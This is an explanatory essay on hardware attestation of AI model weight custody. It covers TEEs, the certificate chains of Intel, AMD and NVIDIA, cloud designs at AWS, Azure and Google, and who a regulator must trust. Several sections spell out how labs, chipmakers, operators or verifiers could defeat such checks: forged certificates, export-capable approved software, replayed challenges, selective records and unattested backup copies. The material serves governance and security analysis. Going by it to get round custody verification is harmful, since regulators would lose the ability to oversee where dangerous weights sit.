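# Who must be trusted when hardware attests to the custody of AI model weights: chip manufacturers, cloud operators and governments

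## What an attestation of weight custody shows, and who must be honest

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large language model contains hundreds of billions of them, and the largest contain a few trillion. To answer a question, a computer runs the user's text through a long series of multiplications with these numbers, so anyone who has the weights and knows the order of the operations has the model. A copy of the weights is an ordinary file that costs almost nothing to make, and the model's developer cannot recall it.

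People outside the lab that trained the model therefore have reasons to care where the file is. Governments fear that a rival state will steal the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for weights, and the top two assume thieves as capable as state intelligence services. A business that has fine-tuned a model on its own records wants to know who else can open the result. Two states that agreed to restrict the most capable systems would each want proof that the other was complying, and Gloria Z argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that no such agreement is viable without verification. A custody claim is a lab's statement about where its weights are and who could read them. The checker is the outsider who relies on that statement, whether a regulator, auditor, customer or foreign state.

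Encryption protects the weights file in storage and in transit, but a machine must decrypt it to run the model, because the multiplications need the actual values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, notes that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at this scale. Most of a custody claim therefore concerns the machine that holds the weights in readable form.

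The usual safeguard is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program, and usually encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. On current servers the program is often an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. A checker in another country, who cannot see any of this directly, can get an attestation, which is a signed report from the machine about its hardware and the software it started with.

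A signature is only as reliable as whoever controls the key. For a custody claim, a trusted party is one whose dishonesty could make the claim false without the checker noticing. Calling a party trusted doesn't mean it is trustworthy, and a good design has few trusted parties.

### How a machine reports on itself

The report starts to take shape when the power comes on. A small program in the chip's read-only memory runs first. Before it hands control to the next program, the firmware, it computes a cryptographic hash of it: a short fingerprint that comes out differently if a single bit has changed. This fingerprint is a measurement. The firmware measures the bootloader in the same way, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. The chip keeps the results in a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite:

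new register value = hash(old register value, followed by the next program's measurement)

The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A tampered bootloader can behave arbitrarily once it is running, but its fingerprint goes into the register before it starts. Nothing measures the read-only program that runs first, so somebody has to vouch for it.

That somebody is normally the manufacturer, which designs the chip, certifies its keys and signs its firmware. Each chip has its own secret key, which certifies the attestation key that signs the reports. A chain of certificates links the chip's key to a root key held by the manufacturer. Gloria Z points out that without this chain, a reader would know only that some key had signed some hash. The root key and the organisation that holds it together form the attestation root. The software company Red Hat describes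 it as a single point of failure, because if the root key leaks, every report that depends on it loses its value.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory, so a report from the server's central processor (CPU) covers only part of the route that the weights take. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for data centres, has its own identity and certificate chain, and it can set up an encrypted link with the CPU. The checker therefore receives two reports, often from two manufacturers.

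Most checkers will rely on a verifier, a service or program that checks the signatures in such reports, compares the measurements with the expected values and reports the result. If the result is good, key release can follow, in which whoever holds the decryption key for the weights hands it to the machine that passed. Until then the encrypted model is inert, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* puts it. The report therefore controls access to the weights, because a machine that cannot produce an acceptable attestation does not get the key.

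### Who fills which role

The common vocabulary for these exchanges comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The document has only informational status. It names the roles and the messages that pass between them, and leaves formats and products to others. Applied to weight custody, the roles usually fall out like this:

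| Role | Task | Who usually fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the report about itself | A server with its GPUs, in the operator's building, running the lab's software |
| Endorser | Vouches that the chip's keys are genuine and that it measures correctly | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The manufacturer for its firmware, the cloud provider for its start-up software, the lab for the program that runs the model |
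| Verifier | Compares the report with those values and issues a result | A chipmaker's or cloud provider's service, or open-source software that anyone can run |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The service that holds the decryption key, and after it the checker |

The last row is more complicated than it looks, because a custody claim has two relying parties. Birkholz and colleagues give the protection of a machine-learning model as one of their use cases, and there the relying party is the model's owner, who wants to know that a device is sound before sending it the key. A custody claim adds a checker, who wants to know that the owner's key went only to sound machines. The same report has to satisfy both, and they may want different things from it.

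RFC 9334 also allows one company to hold several roles. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the lab uses Intel Trust Authority as the verifier for its encrypted model service. On an Intel server, Intel therefore both certifies the chip and judges the report. This is convenient for a customer who already trusts Intel, but for a checker it means that one dishonest company could falsify both the certification and the judgment. Whoever writes the verifier's policy also has power, because the policy determines what counts as a pass.

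In an ordinary self-report, "the witness is also the suspect", as Sokolov writes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026). Attestation improves on this to the extent that parties other than the lab build the hardware that produces the evidence and check that evidence. Sokolov cautions that this moves the need for trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier's independence rather than removing it.

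The checker may be able to choose the verifier, depending on how the messages travel. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the lab's machine sends its report to a verifier and presents the result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the checker receives the report and passes it to a verifier it chooses. A checker with some technical competence can even run the verifier on its own computer, so that it doesn't have to rely on another company's honesty for that step. The manufacturer must be honest in either model, because the verifier still needs the manufacturer's root certificate, and usually its reference values, to check the report.

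### Isolation, measurement and physical custody

In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, distinguishes three assurances that are often conflated. Isolated execution keeps other software out of the program's memory. Measurement identifies the software and settings the machine started with. Physical custody concerns who holds the machine and whether they protect it from tampering. A chipmaker's standard attestation covers isolation and measurement but not custody, because a chip cannot detect whose building it is in.

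The engineer's example came from Google's cloud. Google published the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel server could run the same firmware in a basement and get a report that looked exactly like one from a Google data centre. Both reports would be accurate, but neither would state where the server was.

The machine's location matters because someone with physical access can try attacks that the isolation was not designed to resist, including extracting the key that signs the reports. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access, along with leaks through side channels such as timing, among the risks its service does not fully eliminate. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a verifier may reasonably accept devices on its own premises and refuse identical ones elsewhere, and that an owner might want to run an endorser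 that vouches only for its own devices.

An operator endorsement is a statement of that kind, in which the company that houses and runs the machines signs a declaration that a particular chip is in its physical custody. It fills the gap only if the operator is honest. If the operator is a cloud provider, the checker has one more company to trust. If the lab runs its own data centre, the checker is relying on the lab's word about itself, which the checker was trying to avoid.

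Measurement identifies a program, but a matching hash does not show that the program is safe to trust with the weights. Someone has to read the source code to judge that, and an attestation does not show whether anyone has. RAND's requirements for the two highest security levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, call for protection against physical attack and also for code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed, so that the program inside the TEE does not itself leak the weights.

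### A key release, step by step

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for releasing model weights under these conditions. It is for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on infrastructure they control. Pogorelec covered the release in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), and OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explained the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Suppose a lab uses the specification to place a frontier model in a data centre abroad, and tells a regulator at home that only approved, isolated machines there can open the weights.

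The lab first encrypts the weights and draws up the manifest, a file that identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the serving software that may decrypt them and sets out what evidence the hardware must supply. Both the lab and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, sign it. A dishonest lab has its best opportunity to cheat at this stage, before any chip is involved. It can approve a serving program with an export function. Every later check would then pass and give accurate results while the program exported the weights. Siddique warns that an approved measurement does not establish that the software is safe. The lab could also enter the fingerprint of a weaker model and tell the regulator that it belongs to the frontier model. To catch these lies, the regulator would have to examine the serving software and know the real model's fingerprint, and the protocol provides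 for neither.

A machine in the data centre asks the custodian's key broker for a challenge, a random value that is valid once. The signed report includes this value, so nobody can submit a report from last month, when the machine was still in order. A dishonest broker could reissue an old value and accept the old report that contains it. The regulator would have trouble noticing, because the challenge shows only the broker that the report is fresh. Unless the regulator sends its own challenges, it has to trust the custodian on this point.

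The machine returns a CPU report and, where the policy requires one, a GPU report. This evidence ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key for the exchange. The data centre's operator can block or delay the reports, but it cannot alter them without invalidating the signatures unless someone on its staff has extracted a signing key from the hardware. The manufacturer could do more damage with less effort. It could certify a key that is not in any chip, and the holder of that key could sign a report that passes verification for a machine that does not exist. It could also sign firmware that reports the approved measurement regardless of what is running. Either deception would get the model key delivered to a computer whose owner can read everything on it.

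Next the broker checks the certificate chains, the signatures, the freshness of the evidence, whether any of the keys have been revoked, and whether the measurement is on the approved list. If every check passes, it encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the machine's temporary key can open it. An impostor who relays another machine's good report therefore cannot read the model key. But the broker controls access to the model key throughout, so a dishonest custodian could give the key away without attestation or record a refusal as a pass. If the broker leaves the checks to an outside verifier, the verifier's operator could also turn a failure into a pass, and neither the custodian nor the operator would need to tamper with a chip.

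The permission also expires. The serving software must renew it at set intervals, or else stop serving and wipe the key. This safeguard works only if the software follows the specification and has a reliable clock. An operator who supplied a false time might keep the software serving after the permission had expired.

Finally, the regulator reads a record of these events. The Linux Foundation (2026) has announced TRACE, an open specification for hardware-attested evidence about AI systems as they run, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII. A shared format would make such records easier to read and compare, but the same parties would still hold the signing keys, including some of the companies that support the format. A lab could also mislead the regulator by submitting only the records of releases that went to approved machines, because valid signatures on individual records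 do not prove that the set is complete.

Sokolov's small experiment tied a record of an AI agent's action to a signed report on the machine's state, which included a fingerprint standing in for the model. The checks detected a mismatch when Sokolov changed the fingerprint. A replayed report failed the freshness check, and a forged record failed when presented with a genuine report. The security chip was emulated in software, so the experiment tested the logic of tying the record to the report but not the strength of real hardware.

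The tests of the Weight Custody Manifest call for similar caution. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud, and that two independent builds of the software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The introductory demo in the public kit shows much less, because it runs the broker and the protected workload in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran a public example, the broker correctly released the placeholder for an approved measurement and refused it for an altered one, but the run involved no weights or protected hardware.

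The kit passes all 91 cases in its test suite, which cover the manifest's signatures, the conditions for release, custody while the model runs and the lineage of derived models. But the tests use synthetic certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU reports, and Siddique calls them a self-test rather than independent certification. Passing them is therefore evidence that the code follows its own rules. A builder who wants evidence about hardware has to separately test the machines they plan to use, and even that would not show whether a valid signature came from the chip or from a key that an attacker had already extracted from it.

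### Theft from the lab and deception of the checker

A manufacturer could use the imaginary machine with the certified key to steal from the lab or to help the lab deceive a regulator. In the first case, the broker sends the model key and the manufacturer reads the weights. In the second, the lab shows the regulator a spotless report while the weights sit on an ordinary server that any engineer can log into. The forged report might be identical in both cases, but only in the first does someone close to the transaction, the lab, have a reason to look for the forgery.

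A lab that fears theft can choose its operator, write penalties into the contract, send inspectors and insist on running the key broker itself. These precautions also help the checker. If the lab takes part in the deception, the checker loses those safeguards, because none of the companies involved has lost anything. Deceiving the checker can also be easier than stealing the weights. A thief has to reach the decrypted weights and remove them, while a deceiver needs only one false signature, or a genuine signature on a program that lets the weights out.

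Confidential computing was developed to prevent theft, specifically by a host that spies on its tenant. Cohere describes the technology as a way to stop the cloud operator from reading a virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA promises that, under its reference design, a model provider keeps exclusive control of its weights when the model runs on a customer's premises. Siddique told Pogorelec that the manifest "protects the model from the customer". Each of these uses protects the lab or the lab's own customer.

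Academic work usually starts from the same assumptions, and *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) states them explicitly. Its adversary may be a cloud provider that fully controls the host's operating system and network, but the adversary is assumed to be unable to obtain an attestation that misrepresents the machine, and it does not control the verifier. These assumptions are reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to give verifiers a safer way to process reports from many kinds of hardware. But a checker who adopted them would be assuming an answer to the main question of who must be trusted.

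Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise describe three parties: the model's owner, the user whose data the model processes, and the service provider. They ask the service provider to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust. None of the three is a regulator who doubts the owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closest to that case when they suggest that the owner of a dangerous model might isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner has no direct access.

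Gloria Z shows why the two problems differ so much. A tenant who rents a confidential virtual machine checks that its own code is running, unaltered, on somebody else's computer. A person who uses a company's confidential service has to check somebody else's code on somebody else's computer, and a matching hash helps little until someone with no stake in the outcome has examined what the code does. Someone checking a custody claim is in this weaker position, and the lab that wrote the code may want to deceive them. A design that works well against a spying host might work badly against a deceptive lab, so deception needs a separate analysis.

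The simplest way for a lab to deceive is to keep a copy of the weights on a machine that nobody attests. An attestation gives no information about such copies, so this deception requires no forged report and no dishonest manufacturer or operator. The lab had the weights in readable form before it encrypted them, at the latest when training ended, and it may have kept backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expressly leave backups outside the scope of their design.

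## The case for trusting the chip manufacturer

For machines that do produce attestations, the confidential computing industry's standard position is that customers need to trust only the chip's manufacturer, not the operator. *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, by Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, summarises this promise before testing it. Customers would no longer depend on a cloud provider to secure its firmware, operating systems and virtualisation software, leaving "only the hardware vendor that implements a TEE as a root of trust".

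NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains why trusting the chip manufacturer appeals to everyone involved. A lab that places its model on another company's servers fears that an administrator will copy it. The server's owner fears that the lab's program is malicious, and the customer who sends in records doesn't want either of them to read the data. All three can rely on the same chip because none of them made it. A large cloud provider also has many administrators, technicians and contractors with privileged access to its servers, and under this view a checker doesn't have to determine whether each one is honest.

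### Three certificate chains

In practice, trusting a manufacturer means accepting its root certificate. The company signs that certificate itself, so no higher authority vouches for it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each build a chain of certificates from their own root down to the individual machine.

Intel has two kinds of TEE. SGX isolates a single program or part of one, and TDX isolates a whole virtual machine. Both use the same chain:

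Intel root → Intel intermediate authority → platform's certification key → attestation key → report

Intel puts a secret into each processor at the factory. A small program signed by Intel derives the certification key from that secret and the processor's firmware version, and Intel issues a certificate for that key. A second Intel program, the quoting enclave, generates the attestation key, which the certification key signs. When a TDX virtual machine requests a report, the processor collects the measurements and the quoting enclave signs them. The verifier follows the signatures up to Intel's root certificate. It also downloads an Intel-signed list of current firmware versions, because a genuine processor with old firmware may have known vulnerabilities.

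AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, SEV-SNP, has a shorter chain:

AMD root key → AMD signing key → chip's endorsement key → report

AMD's chips sign attestation reports directly with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. A security processor inside the chip derives this key from a secret unique to the chip and from the firmware's version numbers, so old firmware cannot produce the signature of a newer version.

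Cloud providers can load a variant of the VCEK called the VLEK. *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, 2026) says that the VLEK depends on both the chip's identity and a seed belonging to the provider, and that AMD and the provider endorse it together. Its certificate names the provider instead of the individual chip. Suzaki ran sample attestations on four clouds and found the VLEK at Amazon, while Microsoft, Google and the Japanese provider Sakura used the VCEK. At Amazon, then, the operator is part of a chain of trust that was supposed to contain only the manufacturer, although AMD still signs the certificate.

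NVIDIA's chain is the longest. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traced it on the H100:

NVIDIA root → model → provisioner → device identity → attestation key → report

NVIDIA fuses a device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. As the GPU starts, it measures certain security settings, derives an attestation key from them and uses the identity key to certify the attestation key. The verifier replaces the root certificate supplied by the machine's driver with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

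The verifier requests the report itself only after these checks. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. A second NVIDIA service provides signed files of reference measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware, and verification fails if any measurement doesn't match. Customers who would rather not verify the evidence themselves can send it to a third service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Those who want independence can run the verifier locally, but Intel (2026) notes that the local verifier in Intel's attestation service still gets its reference measurements and revocation data from NVIDIA.

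A checker who accepts the company's root is also trusting the conduct of several offices. For the trays that hold its network switches, NVIDIA describes a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and further authorities for the manufacturing facilities that certify the devices.

### Why the GPU's report needs the CPU's

According to Intel's documentation, a GPU on its own is not a complete trusted execution environment (TEE). This is because the weights pass through the CPU before they reach the GPU. They arrive at the server encrypted, and a confidential virtual machine on the CPU receives the model key and decrypts them. The GPU's driver, which runs inside that virtual machine, then encrypts the weights again with a session key it has agreed on with the GPU. It sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in a protected region of its memory.

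If the virtual machine is an ordinary one, the server's administrator can read its memory, including the model key and the session key, even while the GPU's attestation correctly shows that the GPU is genuine and properly configured. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across a cluster of servers, therefore treats the CPU as the anchor for the GPU's attestation.

Intel and NVIDIA have combined their checks in what Intel calls composite attestation. Intel's service verifies the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and embeds NVIDIA's signed result in its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no result.

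So trusting "only the chipmaker" usually means trusting two chipmakers, and dishonesty by either is enough to make a custody claim false. For instance, if the GPU report is false, a sound virtual machine may send the weights to a GPU that leaks them.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

NVIDIA released the H100's confidential mode as an early-access feature in July 2023. When Gu and colleagues examined it two years later, the current release still did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. This was a serious limit for frontier models. A trillion one-byte weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs at least thirteen H100s that constantly exchange data.

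The next generation, Blackwell, closed part of the gap. NVIDIA says its eight-GPU Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and that inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), when the CPU uses Intel's TDX, the protection covers the weights in CPU and GPU memory and on the links between the chips.

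Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, extends confidential computing to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat called it the first rack-scale platform to protect CPUs, GPUs and NVLink in this way. A lab can therefore keep a very large model inside one protected domain. NVIDIA designs both the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU, so the checker no longer has to trust a second chipmaker but depends more heavily on NVIDIA.

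### Confidential Bare Metal

A bare-metal server is a whole physical machine that a customer rents without the provider's virtualisation software. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. It lets frontier developers run sensitive workloads on such servers in other companies' data centres while managing the software themselves. Cohere plans to build the option into its Model Vault service, and Google Cloud is extending support to its machines with NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks.

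The product addresses a weakness in the mainstream view. Scopelliti and colleagues studied confidential virtual machines based on AMD's SEV-SNP at commercial clouds. They sorted the evidence into four levels: genuine hardware, firmware, the core of the operating system, and the remaining system and applications. The manufacturers' reports support the first two levels, but the other two need additional mechanisms. The cloud providers also supplied some of the software, often without a way for customers to verify it independently. Scopelliti and colleagues concluded that customers still had to trust the provider to install secure software and report attestation data truthfully. If the lab installs its own software on a rented server, it should avoid much of this dependence.

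NVIDIA says that labs using Confidential Bare Metal "operate and verify the environment themselves" and keep the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. For the virtual-machine version, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the platform operator is trusted for availability and for launching the machine correctly, but not with readable weights or keys. The key-release authority must apply its policy correctly, and the supplier of the confidential computing software must have implemented that software correctly. The threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels, a corrupt key-release administrator and a malicious software image from the model's own provider.

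The table has seven rows, and none of them is for the chip manufacturer. Its honesty is assumed throughout.

Confidential Bare Metal presumably inherits most of these assumptions. It would still rely on NVIDIA, on Intel or AMD if the server has one of their CPUs, on whoever releases the keys, and on the provider to keep the building secure and the power on. It also relies on the lab, which runs and verifies everything itself. That helps a lab worried about theft, but it is a problem for a regulator checking the lab, because the party under suspicion is both administrator and verifier.

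### Why a manufacturer might be honest

Defenders of the mainstream view can point out that the manufacturer does not hold the running machine, which sits in someone else's building and on someone else's network. A cloud technician who defeats the protection has access to the weights. A chipmaker that wanted them would have to smuggle them out past the operator and the lab, or trick a key broker into accepting a machine the chipmaker controls.

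This argument is good for theft but much weaker for deception by the lab itself. It also fails when the chip designer runs the cloud. Suzaki lists Amazon as the endorser for Nitro, its own isolation technology, so the manufacturer and the operator are the same company. The same overlap exists for AI chips. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and that the TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. elsiejang1 adds that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

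The commercial argument is stronger. NVIDIA sells to companies that compete with one another, and several of them now rely on its signatures to protect their secrets. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, uses NVIDIA's technology with Dell to protect its weights on customers' premises. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its service for processing users' AI requests, to Google's data centres, where Google Cloud says the protection rests partly on Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. If NVIDIA or Intel gave one customer's model to another, every other customer would have reason to fear the same. Customers could eventually switch to AMD, which sells a competing rack called Helios. Many have not yet fully committed to confidential computing. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 18% of organisations had it in production and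 57% were still running pilots.

But customers can only leave over something they find out about. In the same survey, 84% of respondents reported difficulties with validating attestations, which suggests that many might not spot a forgery. A false report that helps one lab mislead a regulator also leaves the weights of that lab's rivals untouched, though the rivals might still leave for fear that the manufacturer would sign other false reports. A manufacturer that had invested in the lab would have a further reason to help it.

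The remaining reason to believe the manufacturer is honest is outside scrutiny, and a study by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University shows both its value and its limits. They modified the GPU's kernel module to watch keys and messages move between the chips. They found, for example, that some signals from a security processor to the driver are unprotected, so an attacker on the host could alter them. They also found that newer drivers use a dedicated key for clearing memory, while older ones reused another key. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

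Only the kernel module was open source, however, and the researchers had to make reasoned guesses about much of the rest. They could not even establish which of two processors on the GPU generates the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents name one and an NVIDIA presentation names the other. Such researchers can catch mistakes in the parts they can inspect, but they would find it much harder to catch a false certificate, which need not leave any trace in the GPUs they buy.

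### One company behind every chip

The obvious objection to trusting the manufacturer is that it concentrates trust in one company, creating the single point of failure that Red Hat warned of. A corrupt holder of NVIDIA's root key endangers every NVIDIA GPU, while a corrupt technician endangers one data centre. NVIDIA also publishes the expected measurements and answers queries about revoked certificates.

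A checker also cannot simply replace the manufacturer's root with another company's. NVIDIA (2026) says that it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips that guard some of its hardware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes spare slots for customers' own certificate chains on the ConnectX-9 network device, but a customer's certificate on that device cannot be used to verify the GPU.

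Splitting the checks on a server among several companies doesn't reduce the trust that weight custody requires in each one. Hydra Host, which offers bare-metal GPU servers, advertises separate checks from Intel, from the GPU and from Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, with "No single root of trust to compromise". But the three checks cover different parts of the machine and none repeats another's work, so one dishonest company could still expose the weights through the part it vouches for.

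The better argument is that anyone who runs a model on a chip already trusts its manufacturer not to have built in a way to read the memory. Sending inspectors to the data centre would not change that. On this view, attestation removes the need to trust the operator without requiring trust in anyone new. That is mostly right, but attestation does give the manufacturer an easier way to deceive. A hidden circuit has to be built into the chip and go undetected through years of examination by outsiders, whereas a false certificate is a small file that the company could give to a single recipient. Defenders can answer that auditing one company's signing procedures is still far easier than auditing every data centre that uses its chips, but this would help a regulator only if the manufacturer let outside auditors watch the signing.

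## The case for trusting the cloud operator

Some engineers who build confidential computing think the industry was wrong to promise that customers could stop trusting the operator. The operator owns the server, controls the building and decides which machine runs which job. On most clouds it also supplies the first program that starts inside a tenant's confidential virtual machine. If a checker has to trust the operator for all of this, designers should say so and make operator misconduct expensive and easy to notice.

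Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025 and blogs as deeglaze, argues in *Move fast, make shit* that customers have to trust their host because any system can be broken, especially by someone with physical access. Once somebody has extracted the built-in secrets of even one processor, a provider can schedule the target's job on that processor and read the data.

Glaze sees no business reason for a provider to attack its own customers. A provider that ordered its staff to steal from customers would also risk its whole business if anyone blew the whistle. Glaze worries more about a provider acting under orders, and thinks confidential computing should leave it unable to hand over data quietly. In a remark reproduced in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Glaze calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model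 and says confidential computing is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

Glaze describes how a provider could make a backdoor harder to plant. The provider closes as many unchecked channels into the virtual machine as it can and signs its firmware so that a version built for one victim stands out. Anyone who wants a backdoor then has to push it to all customers, which gives outsiders a chance to find it. The provider can help them by publishing each release and its source code a couple of weeks early. It can even let the altered version run so badly that customers notice.

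These measures help when the provider wants to resist outside pressure. A provider that had agreed to help a lab deceive a regulator would not want to expose the change, so the regulator needs to know what each cloud's design would reveal without the provider's help.

### AWS Nitro: Amazon signs everything

Nitro is the hardware and software platform Amazon built for its cloud, AWS. A tenant can split off part of a rented server as a Nitro Enclave, a separate virtual machine that shares no memory or processor cores with the rest. The Nitro Hypervisor, the program that divides the physical machine into virtual ones, enforces the separation. Intel and AMD play no part in the attestation, even when the server uses one of their processors.

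AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* sets out the procedure. The enclave asks the hypervisor for an attestation document. The hypervisor fills in hashes of the enclave's software, the time and, if the tenant wants them, a one-time challenge and a public key. The signature leads back to a root certificate that belongs to Amazon and is valid for 30 years:

Amazon root → intermediate certificates → signing certificate → attestation document

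A tenant can download the root certificate, follow the signatures and compare the hashes with the values it got when it built the software. Suzaki did this, and the hashes of the whole image, the operating system's core and the application all matched, as did the challenge.

The attestation is good evidence about the tenant's software as long as the hypervisor reports it accurately, but no outside manufacturer measures the hypervisor. Amazon could install a version that copies the enclave's memory and still reports the right hashes, or sign an attestation document for an enclave that never existed. The tenant would see nothing unusual in either case.

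*Physical integrity*, by an engineer at Ritual, notes that Nitro also lacks the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's designs, so it offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access. But the engineer considers Nitro the cleanest model for anyone who accepts that they must trust the operator. There is one document to check and one company to hold responsible, and because only Amazon can issue the document, Amazon's signature also serves as its statement of custody.

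Enclaves are poorly suited to large models. Ritual found that their only network path, through the parent server, severely slowed demanding workloads. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes attestation documents that resemble those for enclaves but cover an entire rented instance. Both kinds rely on Amazon's root certificate.

### Azure: Microsoft's layer between the tenant and the chip

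Microsoft Azure uses AMD's and Intel's protections but puts its own software, called a paravisor, between them and the tenant. The paravisor is a privileged layer inside the confidential virtual machine that starts before the tenant's operating system. It runs a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that stores keys and start-up measurements in ordinary computers.

On an AMD server, the processor first measures Microsoft's start-up software. The paravisor then requests AMD's signed report and stores it in the virtual TPM. The report includes a hash covering the virtual TPM's public key, which ties the report to that TPM. The virtual TPM then records what the tenant's operating system loads and signs those records with its own key, which Microsoft certifies. AMD's signature therefore covers Microsoft's code, and the tenant relies on Microsoft's code for evidence about everything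 else. Red Hat describes this as two chains of trust, one starting with AMD's root key and the other with the virtual TPM.

Intel's TDX has four registers for measurements taken after a virtual machine starts. In Suzaki's tests on Azure's Intel servers, all four contained only zeros. On Google's servers, three of the four held measurements.

Microsoft's certificate for the virtual TPM shows the tenant that the machine is in Azure, so it serves as the operator's endorsement. The tenant can also verify AMD's signature. But Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that tenants could not put a fresh challenge into AMD's report, because the paravisor had already requested the report at start-up. Tenants also could not rebuild the paravisor and firmware to check the hashes, because Microsoft had not published the source code of the versions it was running.

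At the time of the study, Microsoft was developing an open-source version of the paravisor, OpenHCL, but Azure did not yet use it. When the Ritual engineer reviewed Azure in 2026, there was still no way to confirm that Azure was running the published code, and in its FAQ Microsoft described the start-up attestation on Intel machines as "opaque to the user". Microsoft could add a function to the paravisor that exports a tenant's memory. This would change the measurement in the hardware report, but the tenant would have to accept Microsoft's explanation of the change. A tenant who relied on Microsoft's verifier, Azure Attestation, might not notice the change.

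### Google Cloud: Intel's report on Google's firmware

Google adds less to the manufacturer's evidence. On an Intel server, the tenant gets the report directly from the hardware, and Intel's registers hold the measurements of the firmware and the later start-up stages. Google writes the firmware and signs a "launch endorsement" listing the expected hashes for each release. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how a tenant can download the firmware binary, hash it and compare the result with the endorsement.

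The tenant cannot rebuild that binary from source. A customer who asked about this on Google's forum, in the thread *Open source OVMF binaries*, was told that Google did not publish the code in reproducible form and that changes in compilers and other tools would make identical builds hard to sustain. The customer objected that confidential computing was supposed to move trust from the cloud provider to the chipmaker, which "doesn't really happen" if everyone must trust Google's firmware. The reply was that the signatures show that a release has passed Google's internal checks and is not a one-off for a targeted attack.

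That reassurance depends on Google following its own rules, because it could sign a special build as easily as a general one. A tenant gets stronger evidence by confirming that many other customers run the same release, because researchers at least have a chance of finding a backdoor in a widely used binary.

Google could also leave the firmware unchanged and alter the ACPI tables, which the host supplies to describe the virtual machine's hardware. These tables contain small programs that the operating system's kernel runs. An attack called BadAML, published in 2025, used such programs to read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory. According to the Ritual engineer, Google publishes no signed reference values for its tables. So even if one of Intel's registers contains a hash of them, the tenant has no authoritative value to compare it with.

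AMD servers at Google require more trust in the operator. AMD's processor measures the firmware, but a virtual TPM records the operating system, and Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* states that Google controls the virtual TPM.

Google also decides when the firmware changes, because a virtual machine gets the current version whenever it resets. Glaze gives a good reason for this in *Transparency has value*, which is that after the BlackLotus firmware vulnerability was discovered in 2023, providers could restart machines with repaired firmware faster than most customers would have managed. But a provider can also move a tenant to different firmware without notice. A lab that runs its own verifier would see an unfamiliar hash and could withhold the model key. If the lab relies on the provider's verifier, the provider could update it to accept the new version.

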